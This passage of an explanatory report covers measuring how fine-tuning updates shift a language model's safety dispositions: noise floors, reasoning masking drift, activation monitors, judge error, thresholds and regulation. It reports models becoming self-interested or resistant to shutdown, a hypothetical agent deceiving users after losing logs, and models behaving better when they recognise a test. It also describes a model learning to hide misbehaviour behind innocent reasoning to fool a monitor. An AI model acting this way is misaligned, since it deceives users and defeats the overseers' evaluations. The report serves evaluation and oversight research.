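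In practice, a test needs more replies than this, because replies to the same question aren't independent. In Kaplan's data, this multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. With a threefold increase, a test that needed 4,000 replies would need 12,000. A team that uses only Betley's eight questions has only eight independent questions, however many replies it collects. Kaplan thinks such results can be informative when researchers pool them across many models, but are mostly too coarse to judge one update to one model.

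### Calibrating the test

Kaplan checks a drift measurement on two open-weight models, first by measuring the same model twice and then by measuring versions changed by known amounts. Qwen3.5-9B has a reasoning phase that the tester can switch on or off, while Llama 3.1 8B Instruct always answers directly. The changed versions are LoRA fine-tunes on the same 6,000 medical questions, with the share of subtly harmful answers ranging from 0% to 100%. Kaplan measures drift from the 0% version, a matched benign update, instead of from the original model, so that the general effects of fine-tuning cancel out.

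Thirty questions, each in six wordings, test for self-interest by checking whether the model turns down resources, access or influence that its task doesn't need. Another 30 test whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests test whether it refuses. Llama 3.3 70B labels the replies. In a sample of 60 replies, its labels matched those of the reviewers (Kaplan and an AI assistant) on 96% of the replies that took a clear position.

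In the null test, every version of each model answers every question twice. The true difference between the two sets of replies is zero, so any measured difference is noise. Across 40 combinations of model version and settings, the self-interest rates in the two sets typically differed by about 3 points. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, which is what chance would produce. The judge contributed only 2% to 16% of the variability, and the models' own randomness contributed most of the rest, so adding questions would improve precision much more than using a better judge.

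The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that the test would catch 80% of the time, and it equals 2.8 standard errors. On self-interest, it was about 3 percentage points for Qwen with reasoning on, 6.5 to 8 for Qwen with reasoning off, and 8 to 11 for Llama. It varies because the models start with different aligned rates, and a yes-or-no outcome with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p). That variance is 0.05 at Qwen's aligned rate of 95% with reasoning on, 0.13 at its rate of 85% with reasoning off, and 0.23 at Llama's rate of 63%. Halving the minimum detectable drift takes four times as many questions.

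By this standard, even the most precise of these tests would probably miss the broad update, which raises the rate of self-serving actions by 2 points. Catching it would take roughly 70 questions instead of 30. A handful of questions about lost logs would clearly reveal the conditional update, but a test without them would miss it.

Combining several dispositions into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run on seven dispositions, entirely harmful training lowered Qwen's overall aligned rate by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, although self-interest had worsened by about 18 points. The change in a trait chosen because it moved a lot will tend to be exaggerated, so Kaplan wrote new self-interest questions for the main study. The drift on those questions was 12 points.

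### A change that reasoning hid

The table shows Kaplan's main results. Drift is measured in points on self-interest, and negative values mean the model became less aligned. The medical column gives the share of answers that were harmful on 240 medical questions outside the training data. The last column shows how far Qwen's activations moved along a power-seeking direction, as a share of the movement at 100% harmful. The direction was obtained with the seven-trait monitor's published code.

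| Harmful share of training data | Drift, Qwen reasoning on | Drift, Qwen reasoning off | Drift, Llama | Harmful medical answers, Qwen on / off | Internal reading, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | | 0% / 8% | 20% |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | | 0% / 25% | 49% |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 | 2% / 42% | 71% |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 | 4% / 51% | 94% |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 | 7% / 54% | 100% |

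At 75% harmful, Qwen drifted by 1.2 points with reasoning on, which is well within the noise, and by 30.4 points with the same weights and reasoning off. The internal reading and the drift with reasoning off had both reached 71% of their full shift.

Kaplan reports a null result along with the largest drift consistent with it. For the 75% model with reasoning on, the 90% interval ran from −2.9 to +0.9, so the bound is 2.9 points, not counting differences of up to about 3 points between servers. The bound holds for the model with reasoning on, but a team that applied it to the weights would be wrong by a factor of ten. Scores from a second judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, also showed no difference.

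The direction of the hidden drift is more certain than its size. In three separate experiments, Kaplan tested the 75% model without reasoning and measured drifts of 30.4, 20.9 and 22.9 points. The effect also appeared outside medicine, where risky financial advice produced a drift of 41 points in Llama. It produced a drift of only 6 points in Qwen with reasoning on, and that result disappeared when Kaplan excluded replies that took no position.

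### How much reasoning it takes

To find out how much reasoning hides the drift, Kaplan stopped Qwen's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens and made it answer. A second experiment replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of filler, either repeated dots or a repeated sentence about thinking carefully.

| Experiment | Before the answer | Drift at 75% harmful | Drift at 100% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
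| Budget | No reasoning | −20.9 | −39.8 |
| Budget | Up to 256 tokens | −4.7 | −20.4 |
| Budget | Up to 1,024 tokens | −1.7 | −15.6 |
| Budget | Up to 4,096 tokens | −4.4 | −16.9 |
| Filler | No reasoning | −22.9 | −38.5 |
| Filler | Repeated dots | −14.9 | −30.8 |
| Filler | Repeated sentence | −14.7 | −27.8 |
| Filler | Own reasoning, 256 tokens | −4.7 | −17.5 |

A few sentences of reasoning removed almost four-fifths of the drift at 75% harmful, even though the model had not finished reasoning in 87% of those runs. Filler removed a little under half as much drift as real reasoning, but this result is uncertain because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant. Kaplan first tried filler with real content, but after a passage about planning a trip to Kyoto, most answers were about the trip.

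How unfinished replies are handled also affects the result. In the main runs, Qwen could use up to 8,000 tokens, and when it ran out before answering, Kaplan discarded the attempt and asked again. This happened at least once on 30% of the questions with the benign version and 40% with the fully harmful one, but almost never with the original model. In the budget experiment, replies that hit the limit seemed to show somewhat more drift than the others, so discarding them may have hidden part of the change.

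### Why reasoning might hide the drift

A model may reach a bad decision in its reasoning and then hide it in its answer. MacDiarmid's team saw this in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, where 40% to 80% of the responses counted as misaligned had bad reasoning but a final answer that looked fine. In Qwen, that combination made up less than 2% of replies. The reverse was more common in the fully harmful version, where 22 of 335 replies paired aligned reasoning with a misaligned answer. Kaplan calls this check coarse because the judge had been validated only on answers.

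Kaplan considers three other explanations, which could all be partly true:

- **Mode mismatch.** The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may have changed mainly how Qwen answers directly. Any reasoning phase would then move the model back towards its older habits, which fits the result with dots.
- **Restored training.** Reasoning may give the original safety training a chance to reassert itself. This fits the finding that real reasoning works better than filler.
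- **A ceiling.** Reasoning raised the aligned rate of even the benign version from 84% to 97%, and differences near the top of the scale have little room to show. But a ceiling can't account for the disappearance of 30 points.

Fine-tuning on the same answers with reasoning included would test the mode-mismatch explanation. If the explanation is right, the drift should then appear with reasoning on. In 2025 James Chua and colleagues trained a larger, 32-billion-weight Qwen model with reasoning off, using only harmful medical advice, and misaligned answers still appeared with reasoning on. This agrees with Kaplan's result at 100%. Nobody has tested whether reasoning hides the drift at intermediate doses in larger models.

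It is debatable whether the 75% model's disposition changed. Kaplan treats the behaviour with reasoning off as the learned disposition, which reasoning masks, much as packing material masks the fragility of a glass. One could also treat answering with reasoning and answering without it as different situations, and say the disposition changed in only one of them. Either way, a safety team should test both settings, because operators often shorten reasoning or switch it off to save time and money.

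### Internal movement without worse behaviour

Fine-tuning Qwen on correct medical advice alone shifted its power-seeking reading about twice as much as the further shift from harmful content. Yet its behaviour did not become more self-interested, and its aligned rate rose from 95.6% to 96.6% with reasoning on and from 82.8% to 87.8% with reasoning off. This result complicates the conclusion, drawn from the hidden drift, that activations are a better guide than behaviour.

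Suppose both movements go in the same direction and the harmful content adds 1 unit. Measured from the vetted checkpoint, the model trained on correct advice scores 2 and the one trained on fully harmful advice scores 3. A team that set its alarm threshold at 1.5 would flag both, and two-thirds of the second model's score would come from training that made it no more self-interested.

The correct advice did lower refusals of harmful requests, by 19 points in Llama and by 31 points in Qwen with reasoning off, although Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons in advance. Some of the internal movement may reflect that drop. Even so, a team relying on a reading labelled "power-seeking" would have looked for the wrong problem.

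Internal readings are also less precise than they seem. Changing the test prompts shifted the readings by only 1% to 3%, but two fully harmful fine-tunes with different random seeds differed by 16% of the full shift on power-seeking and 22% on confidence. Error bars that cover only the choice of prompts leave out most of this uncertainty.

The two disagreements come from what each method measures. The activations are measured on the prompt, before the model has reasoned, so they can reflect what training changed but not what the model will say after reasoning. They also pick up changes unrelated to the named trait. Behavioural tests measure the model's answer, but only in the setting tested. When the activations change but behaviour doesn't, the cause could be a hidden change in disposition or an irrelevant side effect.

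A matched benign update and a test with reasoning off help to tell these apart. For the 75% model, the internal reading moved much further than it did for the benign update, and the test with reasoning off confirmed the change. For correct advice, the same test showed no rise in self-interest. An auditor who can't see activations can get much of the same information by switching reasoning off, if the service allows it.

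### When a judge's errors cancel

If the models under test are more capable than the judge, its labels may be unreliable. Kaplan argues that this matters less for drift than for an absolute safety score, because a fixed judge makes the same errors before and after the update. Suppose a judge marks a share α of the good replies as bad and misses a share β of the bad ones. If the true rate of bad replies rises from m to m′, the rise in the measured rate is

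(m′ − m)(1 − α − β)

With α = 5% and β = 20%, a true rise from 1% to 3% is measured as a rise from 5.75% to 7.25%. Both readings are far too high, but most of the error cancels in the difference, which is 1.5 points instead of 2. The judge's misses still shrink the measured change. Kaplan's medical judge caught only 77% of known harmful answers, so a measured rate of 54% suggests a true one of about 70%.

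Kaplan makes an exception for changes that fall entirely within the judge's blind spots, which the judge can't detect. The argument also fails if the update alters the judge's error rates. Suppose the style update makes the agent's answers so short that the same judge marks 8% of good replies as bad instead of 5%. The agent still misbehaves 1% of the time, but its measured rate of misbehaviour rises by about 3 percentage points. A null test wouldn't reveal this, because it compares two sets of replies written in the same style.

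Judges react to style. In *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026), six models judged whether transcripts of real coding sessions came from tests. The identity of the model that wrote each transcript explained 11.25% of the variance in their verdicts, mainly because of its style. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts as the most like real use. Detecting tests is a different task from rating safety, but this result is a reason to check a judge's labels by hand on replies from both checkpoints.

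### Models that recognize a test

A model that behaves better when it recognizes a test can pass any behavioural comparison, no matter how good the judge is. Researchers call the ability to recognize tests evaluation awareness. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked each model up to five yes-or-no questions about every transcript. The models distinguished tests from real use with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of three commercial developers did better than its predecessors.

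Developers now report evaluation awareness in their own system cards. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 showed significant rates of evaluation awareness and did not always verbalize it. Anthropic also reported that Claude Sonnet 5 verbalized it significantly more than earlier models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of one frontier model because the model voiced such awareness too often for the results to be reliable. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" when a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and then acts on that reasoning in a way that undermines the evaluation.

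Recognizing a test does not always change behaviour. The LessWrong forum post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the audit transcripts, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

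In a small experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings very tentative, and the figures come from a single environment.

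If these results hold up, they show how awareness of testing can distort a before-and-after comparison. With Fable 5.1 as the vetted checkpoint and Fable 5.2 as the updated model, the update reduces cheating by 23 points without the added line and by 46 points with it. The line is identical for both models, but its effect doesn't cancel out because the newer model responds to it much more strongly. A team can measure this by running its questions with and without the line on both checkpoints and reporting the change in sensitivity to testing as a separate form of drift.

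Other evidence is more reassuring. A 2026 study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff, cited by Kaplan, found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. In Kaplan's experiments, judges rated the questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like tests, but answers to the most test-like self-interest questions drifted no more or less than answers to the others. The original Qwen talked most about being tested (on 75% of questions) when the prompt contained 100 harmful medical exchanges, yet its self-interest rate hardly changed. These results make it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the accidental drift in this study, but they don't cover a model that hides a change on purpose. For that case, Kaplan recommends unpredictable questions drawn from real use, along with internal readings, but hasn't tested either defence.

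### Letting an agent choose the questions

An auditing agent can go beyond a fixed set of questions by following up on odd answers. Sheshadri and colleagues gave an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 a limited budget to investigate each of their 56 models with hidden behaviours, then asked it for ten guesses at the behaviour. With ordinary chat alone, one of the guesses was right in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% when another model wrote many text fragments for the audited model to continue outside the chat format, which beat every tool that read the models' activations. The gains largely disappeared on the hardest targets, which had learned their behaviour from example conversations and then been strongly trained not to confess it.

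If an agent asks the two checkpoints different questions, a team can't compare their answers question by question. The team could instead use the agent to find suspicious behaviour in the updated model, then test each guess by asking both checkpoints the same fixed set of questions.

### Repeated tests of deployed models

Outsiders have long used behavioural tests to check whether a deployed model has changed. Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large changes on several tasks. According to Kaplan, they also reported how often the same version gave a different answer when asked the same question again, which was 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. In 2026 Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same model name, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Neither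 study reports the smallest change it could have detected.

Abbas, Hassani and Awad (2026), in *RADE*, propose measuring the share of prompts whose outcome changes between versions for such comparisons. This statistic also needs a null test. If a model gives an acceptable answer 95% of the time on every prompt, two runs of the unchanged model will differ on 2 × 0.95 × 0.05, or 9.5%, of the prompts on average. The statistic counts improvements and failures alike, so it doesn't show whether the model became worse.

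A provider can change a model without renaming it, and may still consider it the same model. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) distinguishes this from the more widely studied case in which a provider secretly substitutes a different model. *Silent Updates* (2026) warns that compliance documents may then describe a version that customers no longer receive.

*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) therefore recommends that the companies using these models run their own checks, with automatic gates that block any update that fails to meet set safety or performance standards. The standards have to allow for noise. A gate that blocked any update scoring more than 2 points lower on Kaplan's self-interest questions would often block a model that hadn't changed.

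## Deciding how far is too far

A company that blocks updates automatically needs a threshold, but none of these measures has a natural one. In the running example, an update that shortens the agent's answers produces a forward KL of 0.72 nats, while one that makes the agent usually deceive users when a log is lost produces 0.00022 nats. Readings also depend on the prompts, the length of the answers and the method of calculation, so a threshold that works for one model may be useless for another. A team has to learn by experiment which readings go with dangerous changes in its own model.

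Researchers also choose what counts as dangerous. Nghiem and colleagues set their threshold at 6% misaligned answers, partly by using cross-validation, which repeatedly holds back some of the calibration data as a check. Another team could reasonably choose 1% or 10%.

### Calibrating a threshold

A team can calibrate any measure of drift much as Kaplan calibrated behavioural tests, starting with the noise floor. Suppose the team trains the same harmless update ten times, changing only the random seed, and the resulting models' distances from the vetted checkpoint average 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.3. Measuring one finished model twice would give a smaller spread because it leaves out the differences between training runs.

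The team then trains matched benign updates on medical, financial and coding data, and these give readings from 1.5 to 3.2. A threshold based only on the noise floor, set two standard deviations above its average, would be 2.6, so some of these benign updates would trigger false alarms.

Finally, the team trains updates it knows are harmful, which give readings from 2.8 to 6.0. Some of these updates should be only mildly harmful, since almost any measure can detect an extreme case. Readings between 2.8 and 3.2 can come from harmful or harmless updates, so no threshold avoids both misses and false alarms.

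A small calibration set leaves the miss rate very uncertain. If a monitor catches all of n independent harmful updates, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Catching all of 30 updates therefore rules out only miss rates above about 10%, and ruling out rates above 1% takes about 300 updates. Checkpoints from the same run aren't independent, so the seven-trait monitor's miss rate of 1.8% is based on only 24 dangerous runs. Nghiem and colleagues give it a 95% interval of 0.4% to 3.6%.

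The choice of threshold depends on the costs of the two errors. Suppose 1% of updates are dangerous and each false alarm costs $20,000 in unnecessary testing. The table compares three invented thresholds.

| Threshold | Dangerous missed | Safe flagged | Cost per update if a miss costs $1 million | Cost per update if a miss costs $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5% | 10% | $2,030 | $6,980 |
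| Middle | 1.8% | 2.0% | $576 | $18,396 |
| High | 15% | 0.2% | $1,540 | $150,040 |

If a miss costs $1 million, the middle threshold costs 0.01 × 0.018 × $1,000,000 = $180 per update in misses and 0.99 × 0.02 × $20,000 = $396 in false alarms. This makes it the cheapest threshold, but the low one is the cheapest if a miss costs $100 million.

Some harms can't sensibly be given a price. Abbas and colleagues, in their framework for running AI systems, leave these harms out of the cost total and cap their probability instead, so no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding the cap. If the team accepts at most one undetected dangerous update in 10,000, only the low threshold qualifies, because the middle one lets through an average of 1.8 per 10,000.

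### How many alarms are real

The middle threshold has the same error rates as the seven-trait monitor. Of 10,000 updates, 100 are dangerous, and the monitor flags 98 of them. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 safe ones, or 198. Only 98 of the 296 alarms are real, about one in three. In general, if π is the share of updates that are dangerous, and FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates,

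P(dangerous | alarm) = π(1 − FNR) / [π(1 − FNR) + (1 − π)FPR]

In the experiment, 46% of the checkpoints were dangerous, and 213 of the 218 alarms were correct. If 1 update in 1,000 were dangerous, only about 1 alarm in 21 would be correct. Developers rarely know what share of updates is dangerous, and the false positive rate is also uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from 0.4% to 4.4%, so if 1% of updates are dangerous, the share of correct alarms could be anywhere from 18% to 71%.

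The absence of an alarm is more informative. Of the roughly 9,700 updates that the monitor doesn't flag, about two are dangerous, so if an update isn't flagged, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 5,400. These figures hold only if new updates resemble those in the calibration set.

The experiment's five false alarms may have been early warnings. Nghiem and colleagues report that all five occurred in runs that later became dangerous, and none in the 12 runs that stayed below the 6% line. But seeing no false alarms in 12 safe runs is consistent with false alarms in as many as 22% of safe runs, so the result offers limited reassurance to a developer whose updates are nearly all safe.

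### Checking again and again

The more checks are run, the more likely a false alarm becomes. If each check has a 2% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 independent checks on safe models is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Successive checkpoints of one run usually resemble each other, so their false alarms tend to cluster, and the chance for a single run would be lower.

The team could keep the total chance of a false alarm at 5% by dividing it among the 50 checks, which gives each check a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. But it would then miss more of the dangerous updates, and it would need to know the number of checks in advance. Sequential tests instead combine the evidence across checks.

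One of the oldest is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total:

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − k)

Here xₙ is the latest reading, in standard deviations above the average for benign updates with the same amount of training. The constant k is an allowance for ordinary variation, often 0.5. With k at 0.5, readings of 0.8, 1.2, 0.3 and 1.5 bring the total to 0.3, 1.0, 0.8 and then 1.8, although none of them is remarkable alone.

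Suppose the alarm sounds when the total exceeds 5. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, a safe model triggers a false alarm about once every 930 checks, and the test detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation after about 10 checks. A threshold on single readings with the same false alarm rate would take about 52 checks to detect that rise.

CUSUM will still give a false alarm eventually. An anytime-valid test limits the chance of ever giving one, no matter how often the team checks the results or when it stops. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. After each new result, it multiplies the score by the probability of that result if the model has changed, divided by its probability if the model hasn't.

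Suppose the team knows that the vetted checkpoint misbehaves in 1% of replies and fears that the updated model does so in 3%, as the broad update does. Each bad reply multiplies the score by 0.03/0.01 = 3, and each good one by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98. After 100 replies, the score is about 11 if four were bad and about 35 if five were.

If the model hasn't changed, the bets are fair and the expected score stays at 1. The score then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 (Ville's inequality), so a team that raises the alarm at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one. If the true rate is 3%, the score takes 230 to 310 replies on average to reach 20.

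A long safe period makes the test slower to detect a later rise in misbehavior. After 1,000 replies from a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, the score is typically around 0.0001. If the rate then rises to 3%, the score takes about 700 more replies just to return to 1. The team should therefore start a new test for each update.

### Using cheap checks to trigger expensive ones

A developer can use the seven-trait monitor to decide when to run the full behavioural tests. Calibration is most of the work, but Nghiem and colleagues point out that the developer can reuse it for many later runs.

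Suppose a trait reading costs $1, a set of paired questions with reasoning on and off costs $500, and a full safety assessment costs $20,000. Fully assessing 10,000 updates would cost $200 million. In a staged design, trait readings for every update cost $10,000, and paired questions for the 296 flagged updates cost $148,000. If the paired questions flag 90% of the remaining dangerous updates and 5% of the safe ones, about 98 updates need the full assessment, which costs roughly $2 million. The staged design costs about 1% as much as assessing everything, and 88 of the 100 dangerous updates reach the full assessment.

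However, an update that the first stage cannot detect never reaches the second. Suppose 10 of the 100 dangerous updates are conditional, and the neutral prompts don't trigger them. The later stages can then catch at most 90, however good they are. The measured miss rate of 1.8% doesn't cover this case, because the calibration data contained no such updates. Nghiem and colleagues likewise say that their evaluation's guarantees don't cover deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognize when they are being tested.

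Random audits help little with rare failures. If the team spends $4 million to fully assess 200 of the 9,700 unflagged updates, it has a 19% chance of including any of the 10 conditional ones.

The money may be better spent on running several cheap measures that miss different kinds of change, and escalating if any of them raises an alarm. For instance, the team could combine trait readings with a comparison of the weights and a small set of prompts about failed tasks. Three independent measures with false alarm rates of 2% each would together flag 5.9% of safe updates.

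The team can also escalate to fuller testing when the stakes are higher. For individual requests, Abbas and colleagues recommend a lightweight first check of how serious a failure would be, as well as how difficult the request is. For updates, this would mean fully testing a model that is about to gain the power to delete files, even if its readings are low.

### When training targets the measure

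A threshold stays valid only while the reading has the same relationship to the model's disposition as it did during calibration. Rewarding a model for a low reading can change that relationship, because training reinforces any change that lowers the reading, whether or not the disposition changes.

In the earlier two-unit example, the trait score was 0.6 times the brevity unit plus 0.8 times the self-interest unit. Training could lower the score by 0.8 by reducing the self-interest unit by 1. It could earn the same reward by reducing the brevity unit by 1.33, which would make the model wordier and leave its self-interest unchanged.

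Kaplan describes 2025 work by Baker and colleagues, who had a second model read the trained model's reasoning and penalized the trained model whenever the second model caught it misbehaving. The trained model learned to keep misbehaving while writing reasoning that looked innocent. Similarly, a model trained with the penalty described earlier, on movement along a trait direction, learned to represent the trait in other directions.

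Choosing between finished models causes a milder version of this problem. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions and releases the one with the lowest reading. If half the variance in the readings comes from real differences in disposition and half from noise, the lowest reading will be about 1.87 standard deviations below the average, but only half of that gap will be real. The same happens when a team keeps adjusting its training data until the alarm stops.

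For this reason, a team should keep some measures out of both training and the choice between versions. In guidance from December 2024, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) similarly distinguishes between training data, tuning data for choosing among a few trained models, and test data, which is never used in training and should be independent of the other two.

Developers can't train on the measures they hold back, even though some might have made useful training signals. Held-out measures also become less useful over time, because each time developers retrain the model after it fails one, they learn something about what that measure detects. The team therefore needs a supply of new questions and should limit how often it uses each set.

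### Where institutions draw the line

Regulators and developers have had to set thresholds without a good measure of disposition. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) cover companies that modify someone else's model. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on the legal duties of a provider only if its modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training computation, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others.

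The European Commission treats the amount of training as a sign of how much a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed. But if the original model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, further training of all its weights would need about 5 trillion to reach the Commission's threshold. A dataset of 6,000 examples with 500 tokens each is enough to cause emergent misalignment, and it has 3 million tokens, less than a millionth of that amount. The Commission acknowledges that most fine-tuning will fall below the threshold. The threshold is meant to spare small developers a provider's full duties, so falling below it is not evidence that a modification is safe.

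The guidelines aren't legally binding, but they will guide enforcement. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million.

The one-third test doesn't apply to developers that update their own models. The Commission regards all later versions as the same model, but if the model poses systemic risk, the developer must keep assessing that risk throughout the model's life.

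For complete AI systems, a change of purpose can matter even if the weights stay the same. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) explains that moving a system into a high-risk area can create new duties, and that whoever makes the change may become the system's new provider.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, sets its thresholds mainly by capability. One threshold covers models that can significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Another covers models that can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that help double the pace of AI progress.

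An earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model under its existing safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. This distance is how far the model still is from a dangerous capability, not how far it has moved from a vetted checkpoint. Version 2.0, from October 2024, also had triggers for repeating the full assessment, including a fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms) and six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements.

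Anthropic (2026) replaced that approach with version 3.0 in February 2026. It now plans to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, so much of the review happens on a schedule. The reports cover the models' propensities as well as their capabilities, and evidence that a model is not prone to deceive can form part of the case for its safety. But a model could become more deceptive without crossing any capability threshold.

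Medical device regulation offers a third approach, in which a manufacturer can get future updates approved in advance. Under FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the manufacturer submits a plan that lists the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. According to the 2024 edition, the testing method must include acceptance criteria that the manufacturer sets beforehand. Updates that follow an authorized plan don't need a new submission, but significant changes outside it probably do.

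Under this system, an update has gone too far if it makes a kind of change the plan doesn't cover or if it fails the agreed tests. A plan for the hypothetical agent could permit shorter answers and so allow the style update. It would stop the broad and conditional updates only if the acceptance tests measured self-interest precisely enough and included cases where logs are lost.

The FDA also uses a fixed reference in one common approval route, where a manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has an authorized plan for changes, the comparison must use the version from before any changes were made under that plan. A later version can be the reference only after the FDA has cleared it in a new submission.

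The same rule would help with language models. Suppose a gate blocks any update that lowers the aligned rate by more than 2 points from the previous version. Ten updates that each lower it by 1.5 points would all pass, and the rate would fall 15 points in total. A gate that compared each update with the vetted checkpoint would block the second one.
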